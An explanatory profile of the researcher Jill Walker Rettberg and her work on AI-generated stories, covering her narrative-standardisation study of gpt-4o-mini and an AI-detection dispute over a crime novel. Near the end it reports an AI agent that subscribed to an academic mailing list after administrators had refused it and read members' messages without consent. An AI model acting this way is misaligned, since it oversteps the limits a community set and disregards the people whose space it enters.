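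This only partly explains the centre. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have prompted an application that succeeded that year. The centre's subject was also much older than the AI boom. It covers electronic literature, computer games, narratives on social media, computational systems that produce stories, and artistic research, and Rettberg had worked on the first three long before her machine vision project.

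These areas share an interest in "algorithmic narrativity", the centre's term for the interplay between human understanding of stories and processing by computers. The Center for Digital Narrative's *2024 Annual Report* summarises an article in which Jill and Scott Rettberg develop the idea. They start from the cultural critic Raymond Williams's argument that television could succeed only once social and economic conditions were right. They add that a new technology also depends on aesthetics, meaning that people need forms of art and storytelling that suit it.

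Their examples include the Eureka, an 1845 machine that composed Latin verse, and Christopher Strachey's 1952 program for generating love letters. These show that people experimented with automatic writing long before language models. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the article's subtitle that literary experiments "drive technology", since the Eureka was soon forgotten.

Scott Rettberg, the co-author of the sticker novel *Implementation*, had been working with her for years. The structure of the machine vision database was adapted from the ELMCIP Knowledge Base, a catalogue of electronic literature that came out of an earlier project of his. He signs the centre's annual report as Center Director, and her title is co-director. She leads AI STORIES, one of the centre's large projects, and he leads another, Extending Digital Narrative, which explores the creative use of new AI tools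 and organised an exhibition across five Bergen arts venues in 2024. He has also interviewed her about *Machine Vision* in episode 14 of the centre's podcast, *Off Center*.

In 2024 the centre took on ten doctoral students, postdocs and other researchers, and its members produced more than 20 publications. It also supports *electronic book review*, the journal that published Michelsen's criticism of the book.

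### Present duties

Research takes up all of Rettberg's working time between 2023 and 2033, so she does not teach bachelor's or master's students, but she still supervises doctoral students. Her University of Bergen page lists Mick With Berland, who is writing about "the empire of AI"; Ella Holi, who studies how fat people's stories on social media resist stigma; and Jasmine Mattey, whose project is called *Dear Africa/You Have Many Narratives*. Solberg finished her doctorate in 2023, and Kronman and Gunderson finished theirs in 2024.

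She also sits on the steering board of UiB AI, which connects AI researchers across the university's faculties, and is one of the lead researchers in LEAD AI, a programme for postdocs.

Rettberg is an elected fellow of the Norwegian Academy of Technological Sciences, which is unusual for someone trained in comparative literature. The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters also inducted her on 5 May 2025. In the University of Bergen's *Jill Walker Rettberg inducted to the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters* (2025), she says two of her mentors, Per Buvik and Kjersti Fløttum, welcomed her at the academy and told her they were proud of her.

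## What does she study and say about generative AI now?

Rettberg's main project since 2024 has been AI STORIES, which is about the stories that language models generate. The European Research Council is funding it until 2029 with about €2.5 million through an Advanced Grant, which is for established researchers. The council chose 255 of the 1,829 proposals in that round, according to the University of Bergen's *ERC wants to see what shapes the stories AI tells us*.

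A large language model (LLM) generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions of the next token. In post-training, companies train the model further, for example by having people rate its answers, to make it more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text. The makers of story generators in the 1970s programmed in rules about plots, but nobody does this for an LLM. When somebody types a prompt, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The choice usually involves some chance, so one prompt can produce many different stories.

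### The hypothesis

Rettberg's 2023 proposal opens with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had declared its love for a *New York Times* journalist that year. Rettberg thought a reader would expect this from an AI in a story, and the model's training data was full of stories. She therefore thought Sydney was neither sentient nor crazy, two possibilities that some people had raised. She hypothesizes that narrative archetypes in the training data shape what models generate. She uses "archetype" for any recurring feature of stories above the level of word choice and style, such as a villain, three wishes or a wedding at the end.

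Most research on AI bias has dealt with representational bias, the skewed depiction of groups in words and images. For example, a model may portray nurses as women and doctors as men because those words often occur together in its training data. Rettberg is looking for bias in the events of a story. Even if a developer corrected the representational bias, so that a story set in Lagos had a female surgeon and convincing local names, it might still have the plot of an American television film.

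Her main example is Thorbjørn Egner's *Folk and Robbers in Cardamom Town*, a children's book and musical that most people who grew up in Norway or Denmark after 1950 know well. Three comical robbers steal food because they are hungry and do not understand that people have to work. The townspeople catch them taking sausages and chocolate, a kind police officer helps reform them, and they end up saving the town from a fire. In Disney films, the villain usually dies. A model trained mainly on American stories could write about the robbers in perfect Norwegian and still give them a Disney villain's ending. Rettberg adds that Cardamom Town supports the Norwegian justice system's preference for rehabilitation over punishment. This last claim is harder to show, since a country that already believed in rehabilitation might have liked the story for that reason.

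Rettberg thinks different cultures have their own archetypes, and that generative AI models may replace them with a single set.

The proposal also calls LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and says that they do not understand or interpret language. By June 2026, Rettberg's project page said that AI STORIES "challenges" this view, because narrative structure might matter more than vocabulary or grammar. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a retraction. In 2025 she still wrote that LLMs simply generate strings of words from statistical predictions and identify correlations rather than causes. Models have since become much better at mathematics and programming. Her hypothesis about stories does not depend on the parrot comparison, since a system that can reason about mathematics may still produce stock plots.

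She planned the project in three overlapping stages. The first reviews narrative theory and what researchers know about training data. The second is due to begin after 18 months. The team will prompt existing models and train new ones on a single kind of story, such as Norwegian folktales or Indigenous Australian climate fiction, to see whether its structures appear in the output. The third stage should produce a book, provisionally called *A Narratology of AI*, and recommendations for policymakers. The case studies are Scandinavian, Australian and Indian; the proposal had left open a choice between India and Nigeria.

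In June 2026 the team included the postdoctoral fellows Anne Sigrid Refsum, Zahra Rizvi and Jessica Witte, and the doctoral candidate Mick With Berland. Elise Marie Strand Hagen was research assistant, Tone Merete Bruvik managed the data, and Mahaut de Vareilles was research adviser and impact manager. The project was also recruiting a doctoral student in data visualisation.

### 11,800 stories

The first large study began in January 2025, before the experimental stage was due to start. Rettberg and Hermann Wigers, a colleague at the Center for Digital Narrative, repeatedly gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story". A demonym is a word such as "Norwegian" or "Angolan". They took the countries from Statistics Norway's list and dropped places without a demonym, such as an uninhabited island group. They generated 50 stories for each of the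 remaining 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in total, and in February added another 50 with no nationality in the prompt.

They included the odd word "potential" because, in early tests without it, the model often summarised existing novels. When they later tried dropping it again, the stories usually came out in each country's own language, and they wanted English for easier analysis. Even with the word included, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were not in English.

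In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) begin by counting words. The most frequent was "heart", followed by "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village". "Heart" appeared at least 230 times in nearly every country's set, or more than four times a story. Other words varied much more between countries. "Village" was common in most sets but rare in the American stories, which had small towns instead. The counts are rough because they cover only English words, and the tools for other languages were unreliable. One language detector labelled 1,663 different words as Welsh, although most were English and the researchers had not requested any Welsh stories.

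The whole set is almost 20 million words long, and Rettberg and Wigers did not read all of it. Rettberg did most of the close reading, on the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories, and sampled stories from many other countries. She found that the same material recurred after about ten stories from a country. Colleagues from various countries also read stories from places they knew.

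In the typical American story, a woman comes back to her small hometown after stressful years in a big city. An old neighbour or childhood friend tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to pull down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. The titles were as repetitive as the plots, and 23 of the 50 American ones began with "The Last Train". In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some of the Indian protagonists leave their village to get an education, but many return.

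Rettberg and Wigers call this narrative standardisation. The model changed the scenery from country to country and kept the structure.

### Pines, fjords and olive trees

Rettberg was best placed to judge the Norwegian stories. Twenty of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". A girl, often called Freya or Astrid, lives in or returns to a village by a fjord or mountain. She goes into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. The girl restores the balance by organising the villagers or by coming to terms with herself.

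Much of the Norwegian setting is wrong. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and deep forests of towering pines do not usually grow beside fjords. The plot is also nearly the reverse of the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which Askeladden, the Ash Lad, leaves an oppressive family and never considers going home. Instead of organising festivals, he outwits his opponents and wins the princess and half the kingdom.

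Olive trees appear in almost all of the Palestinian stories, and "stand" is far more common than elsewhere, in phrases like "stand firm" and "stand together". In the Norwegian stories, the word mostly describes where people are standing. The Palestinian stories contrast with real events. Their characters are clearly in a conflict, but words such as "attack", "gun" and "kill" are missing. In one story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The protagonist, Amina, organises meetings, a journalist hears of them, the villagers paint murals, and after years of protests around the world a peace agreement lets everyone go home. In another, Amal and her grandmother are picking olives when an army patrol arrives, and they watch soldiers with batons attack a group of young men. The village responds with marches, tree-planting and a festival, but the soldiers come back and the struggle is still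 going on when the story ends.

War is much further away in the Israeli stories. The protagonist often has one Jewish and one Arab parent, or makes friends with an Arab neighbour. The opponents are masked individuals who attack an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants an olive grove for a hotel. Rettberg and Wigers argue that the model turned a conflict between peoples into trouble with a few individuals, which a community project could then settle. This is their best evidence that the standard plot matters, because here it determines how a story can portray a war.

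### Where does the plot come from?

Rettberg and Wigers show convincingly that gpt-4o-mini repeated itself a great deal when given this prompt. Anyone can check this, since they published the stories and the code. Their claim that one plot dominates across 236 countries and territories is less well supported, because it depends on close reading of the stories for four of them and samples from others. To test it, several readers could have classified a random selection of all the stories and reported how often they agreed.

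The explanation is harder to establish because OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained the model on, so Rettberg and Wigers had to reason backwards from the stories. Their strongest candidate is the Hallmark film, a type of American television romance. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films found that 40 per cent had a protagonist returning to the small town where she grew up. Summaries of the films are common online, and self-published romances often follow the same pattern. But the generated stories contain almost no romance, which is odd if their plot comes from romances. Another suggestion is that online reviews of a birch spirit called Freya contributed to the number of characters named Freya in forest settings. That may be true, but nobody can check it without the training data.

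The prompt may also have contributed. Asking for "a Norwegian story" specifies no subject except nationality, so heritage and tradition are an obvious response, and a human writer given the same brief might also write about fjords. Rettberg and Wigers kept human input to a minimum to get close to the kind of story the model produces by default, and they acknowledge that writers who develop a story in conversation with a model get far more interesting results. Their conclusion raises the question of whether the prompt caused the similarity. The 50 stories with no nationality could have helped to answer it, but Rettberg and Wigers do not analyse those stories separately in the article.

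The mildness could instead come from post-training. If people rate cheerful, harmless answers highly, a model may learn to avoid violence and unhappy endings whatever stories it saw first. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) gives some support for this from GPT-4, an older and larger OpenAI model. Stories of gradual decline made up 14.6 per cent of the human narratives but only 1.3 per cent of GPT-4's, while stories of gradual rise made up 4.4 per cent of the human narratives and 13 per cent of GPT-4's. The researchers suggested training on human ratings as a possible cause. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the blandness of the Palestinian and Israeli stories comes from filtering and alignment or from the model itself, and answer "Probably it is both."

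Researchers could test this directly by giving the same prompt to an openly available model before and after its post-training. If the earlier version already wrote stories in which the characters go home to organise a festival, the training data would be the likelier source. If the festivals appeared only after post-training, Rettberg's hypothesis would need revising, but her finding that the stories are standardised would still hold. The models that her team planned to train on single genres could provide similar evidence.

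Witte has since added a comparison with human writing, which the 2025 study lacked. In the blog post *AI-generated stories have longer endings than human stories*, Rettberg describes a preprint in which Witte traced the emotional arcs of the gpt-4o-mini stories and of stories that people had posted before 2022 on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. The model's endings were clearly longer. A long ending fits a plot whose point is that the town is happy again. However, some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the Reddit writers were answering all sorts of imaginative ones, while the model was given only a nationality and a word count.

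Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind avoided that problem in *StoryScope*, a 2026 preprint that compares human and AI stories written to the same 10,272 prompts. They looked at features such as characters' agency and breaks in chronology instead of style. They found over-explained themes and "tidy, single-track plots" across more than 50,000 AI stories, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. The models came from five labs, but their stories were closer to one another than to the human ones, according to Greyling's *LLMs Are Average Machines*. The human story was the rarest of the six versions 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

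So the sameness is not limited to one small model or one short prompt. The study does not establish the cause, because the labs probably train on much of the same text and all use post-training. It also was not designed to test whether models use the same plot in stories for different countries, so that part of Rettberg and Wigers's finding still needs to be tested on newer models.

Their article came out in July 2025 in *Open Research Europe*, a journal that publishes first and adds peer reviews afterwards. The project page now dates it 2026 but still links to the first version.

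### Software as an editor

While the article was in production, the journal sent it back after a "light text edit" by an AI tool called Paperpal. The tool had Americanised the spelling, altered direct quotations, turned "demonym" into "denomination" and changed the name of a researcher, Rafael Pérez y Pérez, to "Rafael Pérez and Pérez". Rettberg and Wigers describe this in their conclusion and warn against adopting such tools without researching their effects. They had used ChatGPT themselves to explore the data and draft code, and found it unreliable but a quick way to try out charts, provided the researcher knows enough to catch its mistakes.

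In November 2026 the same issue came up with a much more famous text. The newspaper *Aftenposten* ran books by the Norwegian crime writer Jørn Lier Horst through Skrivera, an AI detector for Norwegian, and reported that six recent ones showed signs of AI use. One was *The Last Case*, an international bestseller from 2025. In *From action to static descriptions*, a blog post of 10 November, Rettberg (2026) writes that she laughed at the title because so many of the generated stories also had "last" in theirs. Skrivera rated the novel 73 per cent AI, but when Rettberg uploaded it to another detector, Pangram, the figure was 34 per cent. The gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as a measure of how much of the novel Horst wrote.

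Horst defended himself in *Aftenposten*. He uses ChatGPT for research, much as he used to use Google, and to work on his language. *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* (Gram, 2026), a commentary in the Norwegian magazine *Agenda Magasin*, quotes him comparing ChatGPT to an editor or copy editor, with whom he discusses the text and considers suggestions before making his own choices. He says he is the writer and stands by every word. Anne Holt, another crime writer, replied that keeping stories and language human-made is a matter of values and of survival.

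Rettberg examines how AI affected the prose of *The Last Case*, leaving aside the arguments about copyright, labour, energy and readers' trust. She compares the book with two novels in the same series that Horst wrote well before ChatGPT. The new book has more nouns and adjectives, fewer pronouns and verbs, and more passages that describe a setting without moving the action forward. In the earlier books, readers learned about a place from what the characters did there. Other researchers have found similar patterns in fully generated text. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's stories with those of 100 students and found that ChatGPT's had fewer personal pronouns and more positive emotion.

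Comparing the book with Horst's own novels is a better method than relying on a detector, because the author and series stay the same, but three books are a very small sample. A writer's style can drift over a decade, and a different case might need more description. Her comparison is consistent with both Horst's account and his critics', since a human editor can also change an author's style. However, it makes it harder to argue that AI editing doesn't change the style. She acknowledges that the book had good reviews and that its readers may not care.

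The question affects public spending in Norway, where the state buys copies of most published books for public libraries. Rettberg notes that Arts Council Norway recently decided to stop buying AI-generated novels unless the AI serves a specific aesthetic purpose. Gram used her analysis to ask why the state should spend so much to protect the Norwegian language if authors let language models flatten it.

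### A bot on the mailing list

Rettberg's other public intervention that autumn was about scholars' own conversations. On 15 October 2026, an AI agent, a program that can act online with some independence, e-mailed the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list. The agent, Velvet Vale (2026), described itself in *Introduction* as "an AI identity" that had been reading the list for several weeks. It asked whether an openly identified AI could take part in an intellectual community, and offered to stop posting if it was unwelcome.

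Julian Hopkins of the University of Glasgow replied within minutes that the person who had created the AI agent should introduce it and explain the experiment. Alex Hanna wrote that she did not consent to an AI agent ingesting the list's messages. The administrators of the list, which has more than 7,500 subscribers, removed the account the same day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026). They had already refused it once, but it had somehow subscribed anyway.

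In a blog post on "three strategies for protecting human spaces from bots", Rettberg argued that mailing lists should be clearer about copyright, set explicit rules for bots, and perhaps consider more inventive tactics against them. Her support for rules is a noticeable change from 2005, when she compared attempts to control the web to Australia's rabbit-proof fence, though a community setting terms for its own list is different from a government blocking blogs. The first two strategies would help most with people who want to behave well. The list the agent joined already required real names and could ask applicants for a CV. The agent also announced what it was, which an agent with a plausible human name and an invented CV would not have done.

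There is no known public statement by Rettberg on catastrophic risks from AI.
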